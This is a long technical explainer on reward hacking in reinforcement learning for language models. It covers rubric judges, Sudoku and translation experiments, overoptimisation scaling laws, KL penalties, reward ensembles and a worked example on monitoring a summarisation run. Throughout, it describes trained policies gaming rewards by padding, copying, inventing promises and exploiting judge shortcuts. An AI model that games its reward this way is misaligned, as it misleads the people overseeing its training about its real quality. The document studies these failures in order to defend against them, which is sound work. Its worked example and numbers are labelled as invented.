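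Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72% while Claude's had fallen to about 28%, and the gap had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone would not explain the scores moving in opposite directions, because a stricter judge would produce a constant gap. Late in training, the replies were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

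Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of the apparent progress was false. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the check 25 steps earlier, they calculated the share, by weight, that all three judges on a stronger panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | False new credit, medical | False new credit, science |
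|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% medical, 75.8% science | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% on both | 15–21% | 19–28% |

The 83% agreement rate was measured on replies from a model that had not yet trained on the judge's scores, so it does not show how reliable the judge is once training begins. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving at the last check.

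The false credits fall into three groups of similar size, illustrated here with the parcel rubric. The judge may accept a reply that meets only part of a criterion, such as one that gives a refund date but not the required instructions for claiming. It may infer something the reply never states, such as an apology. It may also accept a loosely related statement, such as "your parcel is on its way" when the criterion requires the parcel's location. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Splitting criteria that contain several requirements should help with the first group, which accounts for 36% of cases.

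Yang and colleagues tried *rubric dropout*, a cheaper remedy that keeps the weak judge. At each training step, it omits a random part of the rubric, the same part for every reply to a prompt. In the parcel example, reply B always beats reply A under the full rubric. If one of the five criteria is dropped at random, reply A wins two times in five, when the dropped criterion is the location or the apology. Training then reinforces the false promise much less consistently.

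Leaving out about half of the criteria raised Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical prompts and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science questions. Removing near-duplicate criteria together improved the scores further, because any remaining copy would keep rewarding the same shortcut. Giving more weight to the criteria on which replies differed most lowered the medical score to 27.0%.

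Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and it barely changed the best score reached during training. A team that regularly checks its policy with a stronger judge could keep the version with the best score, which was 31.2% in the ordinary medical run. Dropout is more useful to a team that can't identify the peak.

### What a rubric leaves out

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward a worse reply. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the policy trained on the stronger judge's medical scores with the model it started from. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's replies scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for concision.

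The panel could be wrong as well, but judges usually favour longer replies, and here it preferred the shorter ones.

The likely cause is that the criteria mostly reward including something. Inclusion carries 75% of the weight in the parcel rubric and 90.2% in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used, where only 8.6% was for being correct or avoiding something unwanted. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Replies became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

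Negative criteria are the obvious remedy, but they have to describe mistakes that the policy makes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a model can't easily predict which errors will be common.

In early runs by Viswanathan and colleagues, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. They therefore added a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the reply address the request directly and without irrelevant material. Writing the other criteria after seeing sample replies, rather than from the request alone, raised the FollowBench score from 72.8 to 75.3 but made no real difference on InFoBench.

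Samples collected before training can't show habits that the policy develops later. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, therefore add criteria during training by comparing the current policy's replies with those of a reference policy. They report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics. If the policy starts making unfounded promises, for example, the model that writes the criteria can add one against them, but only if it notices the problem when comparing replies.

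### When to use a rubric instead of a reward model

A rubric is the better choice when experts can state what a good answer must contain, when requests come with explicit requirements, or when nobody has collected human comparisons. It is easier to correct, because a designer can see which criterion is responsible for a bad reply's score. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics help small judges most, which matters if a team can't afford a large one. A rubric can also supplement a reward for correct answers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining the two did better than either alone.

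A trained reward model is preferable when quality depends on overall impression and plenty of good comparisons exist, as the Skywork model's lead on AlpacaEval illustrates. Reward models were also much better at recognising safe replies in a standard test, where Skywork scored 93.0% and the checklists scored 71.4%. Viswanathan and colleagues say that their method is no substitute for safety training.

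For a large run, the choice may depend on compute. A reward model needs only one pass per reply, while scoring the pairs for 130,000 requests against their checklists took about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Using 5 scores per question instead of 25 cut the time by 55% and preserved much of the benefit, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

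## Why a reward fails under training, and what holds it back

Teams usually begin by checking how often the scores from a rubric or reward model agree with people's judgements on a fixed set of texts. Good agreement is necessary, but it doesn't show that the reward is safe to train on, because training changes which texts the reward has to score.

Suppose a reward is correct except on the one text in 2,000 that contains an odd phrase, which it scores 1 point too high. This error lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points. But in the formula for the best policy, the extra point multiplies the probability of such texts relative to other texts by e^(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If all other texts have the same reward, the policy will use the odd phrase about 92% of the time. The accuracy figure is still correct for the test set, but most of the policy's texts now contain a phrase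 that is rare there.

### Three ways to overrate bad text

Pang and colleagues produced this failure deliberately, using Sudoku grids written out as 81 digits. The policy read between 36 and 80 of the digits and had to complete the grid without breaking the rules. The reward was a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid, and a program could check whether it really was. The researchers built a different flaw into the classifier's training data in each experiment:

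| Flaw in the training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Average reward in training | Valid grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of examples wrongly labelled valid, all ending in 7 | 99.3% | Above 0.8 | Under 15% |
| 99.9% of invalid grids repeat a digit in the last nine places | 99.9% | 0.98 (outputs without a repeat) | 7% (outputs without a repeat) |
| Every example ends in 1 | 96.5% | Above 0.8 | Under 10% |

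The first row shows *mislabelling that follows a pattern*. The data contained a million grids, and the only ones ending in 7 were 500 invalid grids labelled as valid. The classifier therefore accepted all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that it was tested on. During reinforcement learning, the share of the policy's outputs ending in 7 rose to about 85%. A model trained by supervised learning on the grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, still completed 74.7% of grids correctly, so the same errors did far more damage through the reward.

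In the second row, every label is correct, but a *naturally occurring correlation* misleads the classifier. Almost all of the invalid grids repeated a digit near the end, so the classifier could do well by checking only for repeats. The policy learned to avoid repeats near the end and broke the other rules instead.

The same thing happened in Chinese-to-English translation. Pang and colleagues trained a model to predict, word by word, whether experts would mark an error, and used its predictions as the reward. The experts had left 98.3% of the ellipses ("...") in their data unmarked, probably because an ellipsis is rarely the mistake in a bad sentence. After training, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. BLEU never rose above 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the supervised model. In another run, the policy favoured the word "conduct", and its translation of a sentence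 about the Zika virus described countries that "have been able to conduct the evidence". The researchers suspect that if such words were banned, the policy would just favour others that are harder to notice.

The third row shows *inputs that the training data does not cover*, which statisticians call covariate shift. The classifier wrongly accepted only 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 ending in other digits. Its training did not determine how it should score the second group.

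The real data used to train reward models has similar gaps. In one summarisation task, the reward was a checker whose training examples were all at least seven tokens long. More than 90% of the trained policy's summaries had one or two tokens. In German-to-English translation, the reward was BLEURT, a network trained on expert ratings of translations, hardly any of which were long and repetitive. Among translations of long sentences, those in which over 40% of the three-word sequences were repeats scored 42.7 on average, slightly more than the 42.3 for those with little repetition. Repetition and reward both increased during training.

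Pang and colleagues say they show that such failures can happen but do not measure how often. Their models were small, and in the Sudoku experiments they chose the β that gave the highest reward, a choice that favours reward gaming.

### The rise and fall of quality

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how an ordinary reward model fails as optimisation continues. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised policies to score well on the proxies and tracked the large model's score, which they call the *gold* score.

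Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. The gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β (not the KL penalty coefficient) sets the later decline. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, where the gain is 1.25, and returns to zero at d = 5. The peak corresponds to 6.25 nats, or choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples, so best-of-n would need too much computation to reach the worst of the decline.

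Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each update starts from the last policy, so the divergence can keep growing. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 2.7, or 7.4 nats, and returns to zero at d = 7.4, or 55 nats. (The formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.) In the experiments, reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so a divergence that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

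Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined later. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but making four passes over the same data made no difference. A larger policy gained less from training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

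Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to texts unlike those in the reward model's training data, which is the problem of uncovered inputs again. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and apply this to lengths at which it is no longer true. Random error can't explain the decline by itself. If the proxy is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the proxy is real and quality never falls.

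The gold model leaves out human labellers' mistakes, but Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall when people were the judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

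### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, which limits how good a response the data can identify. The divergence K sets a limit of its own, so the gain is at most

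σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches about log(pM), further divergence can't bring any more improvement and may lead to over-optimisation.

To test this, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that each proxy reached rose in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The exact form is therefore less certain than the main result, that each further gain takes far more data than the last.

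If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%. Doubling the data increases the useful divergence by log 2, or about 0.7 nats, whatever p is. A team can use this to adjust a limit that already works, but not to find one. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an idealised form of KL-penalised training, without training a policy or using human labels.

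They also repeated the test with noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's preference, and √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation. In the Sudoku task, 0.05% of labels were enough to ruin the policy. The tasks are very different, but the contrast suggests that the pattern in the errors matters more than their number, as it does with labels in classification.

### KL penalties and early stopping

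In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved from its starting point, but at any given divergence it raised only the proxy score, not the gold score. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Later evidence still supports using a KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compared it with a method that rewards varied output and has no reference model. Training with the KL penalty stayed stable. Without it, a 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely at a divergence that did not immediately harm models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. A divergence limit chosen for one model may therefore not suit another.

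The KL penalty fails when bad texts are already fairly likely under the reference model. Pang and colleagues still got repetitive translations with larger values of β, the weight on the penalty, and with support rewards the penalty led to more refusals.

It can also fail when the reward has rare but enormous errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examine *heavy-tailed* errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential as their size grows. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

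Suppose a policy raises its average reward by about 1 point by writing a text that the reward overrates by t points, with probability 1/t, and otherwise copies the reference model. The table shows the divergence if the reference model writes such texts with probability 1/t², which is a heavy tail, or e^(−t), which is a light one:

| Error t | How often the policy writes such a text | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
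|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0008 nats | 1.00 nats |

When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, the policy gets the same extra reward for almost no divergence, so the penalty barely prevents this. Yet nearly all of the policy's texts are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average reward can become arbitrarily high in this way while the divergence approaches zero. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty improves the optimal policy, but they note that real errors are probably not independent.

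Current reward models don't seem to have this problem. In two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal. A search also found token strings that the larger model overrated, but writing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026, at a divergence of 13.35 nats.

An upper limit on the reward rules out this failure, which is one reason to cap a reward expressed in log odds. The limit doesn't prevent ordinary gaming, since the Sudoku reward could never exceed 1 and the policy still learned to write invalid grids.

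### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five language models that differed only in random seed, then fine-tuning each five times on the same preferences. The 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on test data. But when two with different pretraining seeds were each used to pick the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time.

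On Reddit summaries, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of 64 samples, then used a larger reward model to judge each pick against the supervised model's output. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of five that had different pretraining. These win rates may be too high, because the larger model was trained on the same preference data. When the researchers instead used a general language model to judge policies trained by reinforcement learning, they found more gaming of the reward.

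Ensembles of reward models can't correct mistakes that all of their members share. In a dialogue task, about half of the trained policy's responses were lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they copied. A policy trained for factual support wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. In each case, every reward model in the ensemble shared the bias. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles are useful for flagging borderline texts, but their members may agree on the wrong score for texts far from their training data.

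This limit remains with more recent evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training on school mathematics problems with several language models as evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell.

The team also has to decide how to combine the scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several common rules are special cases of one pessimistic score:

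r̃ = −β log [ average of e^(−r/β) over the reward models ]

This approaches the average of the scores as β grows, and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). The paper uses the same β for pessimism and the KL penalty, though it notes that the two values could differ.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 points and the other two give it 0. The mean is 1.6 and the variance 0.64:

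| β | Exact pessimistic score | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

At β = 0.1, the approximation is lower than any score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this but recommend the approximation as the default for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate from a few scores. With the small β common in training on human preferences, this default could make the policy avoid any response on which the reward models disagree. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain average usually performed best or close to it. If all ten models wrongly give a response 2 points, every rule for combining their scores also returns 2.

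A single reward model can also be made pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly use a reward model to select the best of n responses, then train it to lower the scores of those selections relative to ordinary responses. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons, so a response keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

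On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-n against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues also trained a policy on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty, and report it performed well despite moving far from the reference model. This suggests a KL penalty can exclude good policies along with bad ones. The method should help most with inputs the data doesn't cover, such as two-token summaries, because no comparison supports their high scores. It offers less protection against consistent mislabelling, since the second term preserves whatever the labels contain.

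### Fresh labels on current outputs

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model on their judgments. In the Sudoku task, about 85% of the outputs ended in 7 and under 15% were valid. A thousand outputs would therefore include at least 700 invalid grids ending in 7, more than the 500 bad examples that caused the problem.

This works only if the new labels are correct. If something leads annotators to mistake grids ending in 7 for valid ones, they will make the same mistake again. Relabelling therefore corrects accidental correlations and gaps in the inputs covered by earlier labels better than it corrects mistakes that labellers share.

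Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Collecting fresh labels in each of k rounds adds βd log k to the gain. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single reward model has lost all of its gain by a distance of d = 7.4, while four rounds over the same distance would gain 5.1.

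That is probably optimistic. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers expect it to fail when rounds become very short, and they did not test it. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiment gives more direct evidence that fresh labels help, but the benefit was moderate.

The main obstacle is the cost of labelling, especially when the judges have to be experts. The labels also need checking before each retraining, so collecting them in batches, as Stiennon and colleagues did, is slower but safer.

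### Repairing a reward with a correction

If a hand-written reward is mostly right, a team may not need to replace it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the original reward and trains a network to add a correction g:

repaired reward = original reward + g

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. The method then fits the correction, g, to their preferences. A second term keeps g close to zero where the original reward already agreed with people.

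In the parcel example, the rubric gave 0.72 to the honest reply and 0.75 to the one that invented a delivery date. If a person prefers the honest reply, the correction g could fix the ranking by raising that reply's score or lowering the other's. A third term keeps g close to zero for the preferred reply, so g mostly lowers the score of the bad one. A correction of −0.1 would reduce the bad reply's score to 0.65. This suits gaming, where the reward is usually too high for something bad. The method weakens the second and third terms over time in case the reward has other faults.

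In tests on control tasks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It is unknown whether it works as well for language. A network that sees only a few invented delivery dates might learn to penalise all dates, and fluent text allows many more errors of this kind than control tasks do. The method could still suit rubrics, where it would be used instead of adding new criteria during training.

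### Combining several rewards

Most language tasks need more than one reward, and the rule for combining them determines which qualities the policy can sacrifice. An ensemble averages several estimates of the same quality so that their errors partly cancel. When the rewards measure different qualities, such as relevance and factual support, averaging lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

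Suppose one answer scores 1.0 for relevance and 0.2 for support, and another scores 0.6 for both:

| Rule | Relevance 1.0, support 0.2 | Relevance 0.6, support 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Relevance, if support is at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Highest average relevance, with average support of at least 0.5 | Written 25% of the time | Written 75% of the time |

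A *weighted sum* lets a gain in one score offset a loss in another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a gain of 0.4 in relevance makes up for a loss of 0.4 in support, even if the answer becomes unreliable. The weights reflect each score's influence only if the scores vary by similar amounts. If relevance varies by 0.1 among the sampled answers and support by 0.8, support has eight times as much influence at equal weights. Sums are best for qualities that people would trade against each other, such as brevity and a friendly tone.

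A *product* favours balance, since a zero on either quality makes the total zero. But a low score on one quality also reduces the reward for improving the other. If support is 0.05, raising relevance from 0.2 to 0.8 adds only 0.03. Products also require scores with a meaningful zero. A reward model's scores can be negative, so a bad answer that scores −1 and −2 would get a reward of 2.

A *threshold* makes one quality a condition for earning any reward from the other. Han and colleagues' suggestion of rewarding hearts only for helpful responses is an example. Thresholds suit requirements that every text must meet, such as a valid format or a minimum level of safety. The policy gains nothing by going beyond the threshold, so it may settle just above it, where a small error by the checker can let a bad text through. If every sample falls below the threshold, they all earn zero and the policy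 learns nothing under GRPO. Starting with a low threshold and raising it gradually can prevent this.

A *constraint* applies to the policy's average instead of to each text. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) lists constrained training with several weighted reward models among the existing defences against reward gaming. One way to impose a constraint is to train on

relevance + λ(support − 0.5)

and raise λ while average support is below 0.5, or lower it while support is above. This is a weighted sum whose weight adjusts itself, much as Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β to hold the divergence at 10 nats.

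In the example, the two answers earn the same reward at λ = 1. The best policy under the constraint gives the poorly supported answer a quarter of the time, for an average relevance of 0.7 and an average support of exactly 0.5. A constraint on the average may be acceptable for length or refusal rate, but it is the wrong rule for medical advice, where a threshold on each answer would be safer.

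## Testing a reward before and during training

A few hours of tests before training can expose many of a reward's faults. Others appear only once training pushes the policy towards high scores, so testing has to continue during the run. The following example, including its numbers, is invented and shows the steps in order. An online furniture shop wants a model to summarise customer-support conversations for the next staff member to handle the case.

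### Target and reward

The team starts by writing down that a colleague who reads only the summary should be able to carry on with the case. A good summary therefore states the customer's problem, what staff have tried, what they have promised and what remains to be done. The team also describes a bad summary as one that leaves out or invents a promise, confuses the customer's words with those of staff, or takes as long to read as the conversation.

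The reward combines two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = (support + coverage) / 2

Support is the share of the summary's sentences that a checker accepts, given the conversation. Coverage is the share of the four items that a judge finds in the summary.

### A probe set of bad summaries

A *probe set* is a collection of texts whose quality the team already knows. For each of 50 past conversations, the team writes an ordinary good summary and seven degenerate texts. Each degenerate text has to score below the good summary of the same conversation. These are the average results (invented numbers):

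| Text | Words | Support | Coverage | Reward | Reward with length deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary good summary | 70 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Empty | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First three sentences | 40 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Verbatim copy of the conversation | 600 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** | −1.60 |
| Good summary with padding | 100 | 0.96 | 0.80 | **0.88** | 0.78 |
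| True but off-topic | 60 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Praise for the staff | 60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Refusal to summarise | 12 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The verbatim copy and the padded summary both fail the test. The copy contains all four items, and the conversation supports all its sentences. Padding such as "The customer contacted us" raises the score because each extra sentence is true, which lowers the share of any unsupported ones. The team therefore deducts 0.005 for every word beyond 80. This puts both texts below the good summary, as the last column shows. The team has to rerun the whole table after any such change, because a correction for one text can raise another's score.

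The empty text passes, but its score of 0.50 comes from a bug. The program finds no unsupported sentences in it, so it gives it the full score for support. If the policy's early summaries averaged less than 0.50, it could raise its reward by writing nothing, so the team sets support to 0 for an empty text. The table would also reveal a reversed sign, like the one that ruined a sentiment run at OpenAI, because the good summary would then score lowest.

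Probing a reward model with refusals is useful even when nobody expects refusals to score well. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because each probe is only one version of a trick, while training searches for the version that scores highest. After adding the length deduction, the team tries an 80-word extract of copied lines. It scores 1.00 for support and 0.70 for coverage, giving a reward of 0.85, just below the good summary's 0.87. The policy will sample many thousands of summaries and may well find extracts that score higher than the team's.

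Published work offers ways to find more probes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) builds pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as flattery, padding or vagueness, and measures how often reward models prefer the answer with the feature and how often their choice differs from people's. This is more precise than comparing unrelated texts, because nothing else can explain the preference. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search. It used 50 scored pairs of answers to identify six features that one reward model might overrate, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. *One Bias After Another* adds that some strong reward models favour the style of particular language models, so the team could also rewrite its good summaries in several models' styles.

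### Comparing summaries of the same conversation

The next tests use the starting policy's own output. The team samples 16 summaries of each conversation and calculates, separately for each conversation, how strongly reward correlates with length and with the share of copied words. GRPO learns only from differences between summaries of the same conversation, and pooling all the summaries could hide a bias in those differences. Complicated conversations need longer summaries and may also get lower scores, which would cancel out a preference for length in the pooled correlation.

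In the invented results, the reward's average correlation is 0.04 with length and 0.20 with copying. The correlation with copying could be justified, since copied sentences may be more accurate, so the team asks staff to find pairs of equally useful summaries. The reward scores the summary with more copying higher in 58% of these pairs, when it should do so in about half. The bias is small, but training can amplify it, so the team decides to track copying during the run.

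Scores for summaries of the same conversation also need to differ enough to rank them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter judge was accurate on a fixed test set but gave almost identical rewards to different answers to the same prompt. Training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose scores varied more, produced a better policy. The paper examined this variation in only eight groups of four answers per judge.

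The team should also count how often the starting policy includes each of the four items. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a small model on prompts with two constraints and gave half a point for each constraint it met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only answers that met both constraints could lead it to learn both, but in other cases this stricter reward failed and partial credit worked. If the shop's starting policy states the problem in 95% of summaries but the promise in only 10%, the team should report coverage of each item separately.

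Finally, the team measures how often the reward matches people's preferences, both on random summaries and on those with the highest rewards. In the example, the reward matches staff preferences on 76% of random pairs but on only 57% of pairs drawn from the ten highest-scoring summaries of a conversation. Some decline is natural, because good summaries are harder to tell apart. To see whether this decline matters, the team uses the reward to pick the best of several samples and asks staff to compare the pick with a random summary. Staff prefer the pick 66% of the time when it is the best of 4, 74% when it is the best of 16 and 75% when it is the best of 64.

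This test approximates training with little compute, and a falling percentage would be a warning. However, it covers only the early part of training, because choosing the best of 64 corresponds to a divergence of at most about 3.2 nats, while the final summarisation policies of Stiennon and colleagues reached 14 and 18 nats.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also recommends testing how well a reward model picks the best sample from one's own policy. In its experiments with image captions, retraining the reward model on checked outputs from the policy improved its picks but lowered its score on a standard benchmark.

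### How well benchmark scores predict training results

A team that uses an existing reward model will probably start from a benchmark such as *RewardBench 2*. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts on factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so random guessing succeeds on these 25% of the time.

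The benchmark score predicts best-of-n sampling results well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models that each picked the best of 16 answers. But in PPO training with 17 reward models, the score only helped identify the weakest ones. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies.

Some reward models with high scores produced poor policies when used in training. This happened mainly when the reward model and the policy came from different model families, and also when they had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a high score is necessary but not sufficient for good training. They advise teams to follow the recipe of a top reward model, starting from their own policy's base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

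Other studies have also found that benchmarks predict training results poorly. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the trained policy. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between accuracy and improvement after training, both measured with another reward model rather than by people, was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users and found rank correlations with PPO results of 0.03 to 0.37.

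One reason benchmark accuracy predicts training results poorly is that benchmarks contain other models' answers, whereas training applies the reward to the policy's own, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out. Another is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If a reward model ranks two bad summaries in the wrong order but scores both below the policy's average, training will make both less probable, so the mistake does little harm. Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that ignores such mistakes. It usually predicted results better, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

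A reward model can also choose the right answer for the wrong reason. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained separate copies of the same policy with two judges that explain their choices. The judges' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, and the training reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving, but the other's performance collapsed. On one benchmark, the judge used to train the policy that collapsed gave reasons that didn't match the reference explanation for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for the other judge. This compares only two judges, but reading a sample of a judge's reasons is easy and could reveal that it rewards bullet points over useful advice.

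Surface features may help a reward model score well on the benchmark itself. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such shortcuts, found that apologetic refusals in the safety part of RewardBench 2 always appeared in the preferred answer. A reward model that overrates apologies could therefore do well there, but the shop's refusal probe would reveal the flaw.

### Monitoring the run

Before training starts, the team chooses a held-out evaluator. For each of 200 conversations that the policy never sees in training, a staff member reads only the summary and answers four questions about the case. The held-out score is the share of correct answers. It measures the target fairly directly, and the answers never enter the reward. By contrast, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used occasional audits to bring a trusted score into the reward, and acknowledged that the score was then no longer a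 neutral evaluator of those runs.

A language model would be a cheaper held-out evaluator, but the team would need to check its judgements against people's on summaries from late in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluator's match with the ordering of an existing dataset did not establish that people would agree with the evaluator on the trained policy's output.

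The team plots the held-out score beside the reward, length, copying, refusals and variety. Variety is the share of distinct word pairs across eight summaries of one conversation. A habit that nobody measures can't trigger a warning, as OpenAI found with sycophancy in April 2025. The team also sets three rules in advance:

1. Stop if the held-out score falls more than 4 percentage points below its best value.
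2. Pause and investigate if the share of copied words or refusals changes by more than 10 percentage points between checkpoints.
3. Read the 20 highest-scoring summaries at every checkpoint, even if the plots look normal.

The limit of 4 points allows for random variation in the score. With 800 answers, about 80% of them correct, the standard error is about 1.4 points for one score and about 2 points for the difference between two checkpoints. Answers about the same summary are not independent, which increases the error, but using the same conversations each time reduces it.

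This is the log (invented numbers):

| Step | Reward | Held-out score | Words | Copied words | Refusals | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 74% | 71 | 24% | 1% | 0.62 |
| **200** | **0.84** | **81%** | **73** | **29%** | **1%** | **0.60** |
| 300 | 0.89 | 76% | 78 | 51% | 1% | 0.52 |
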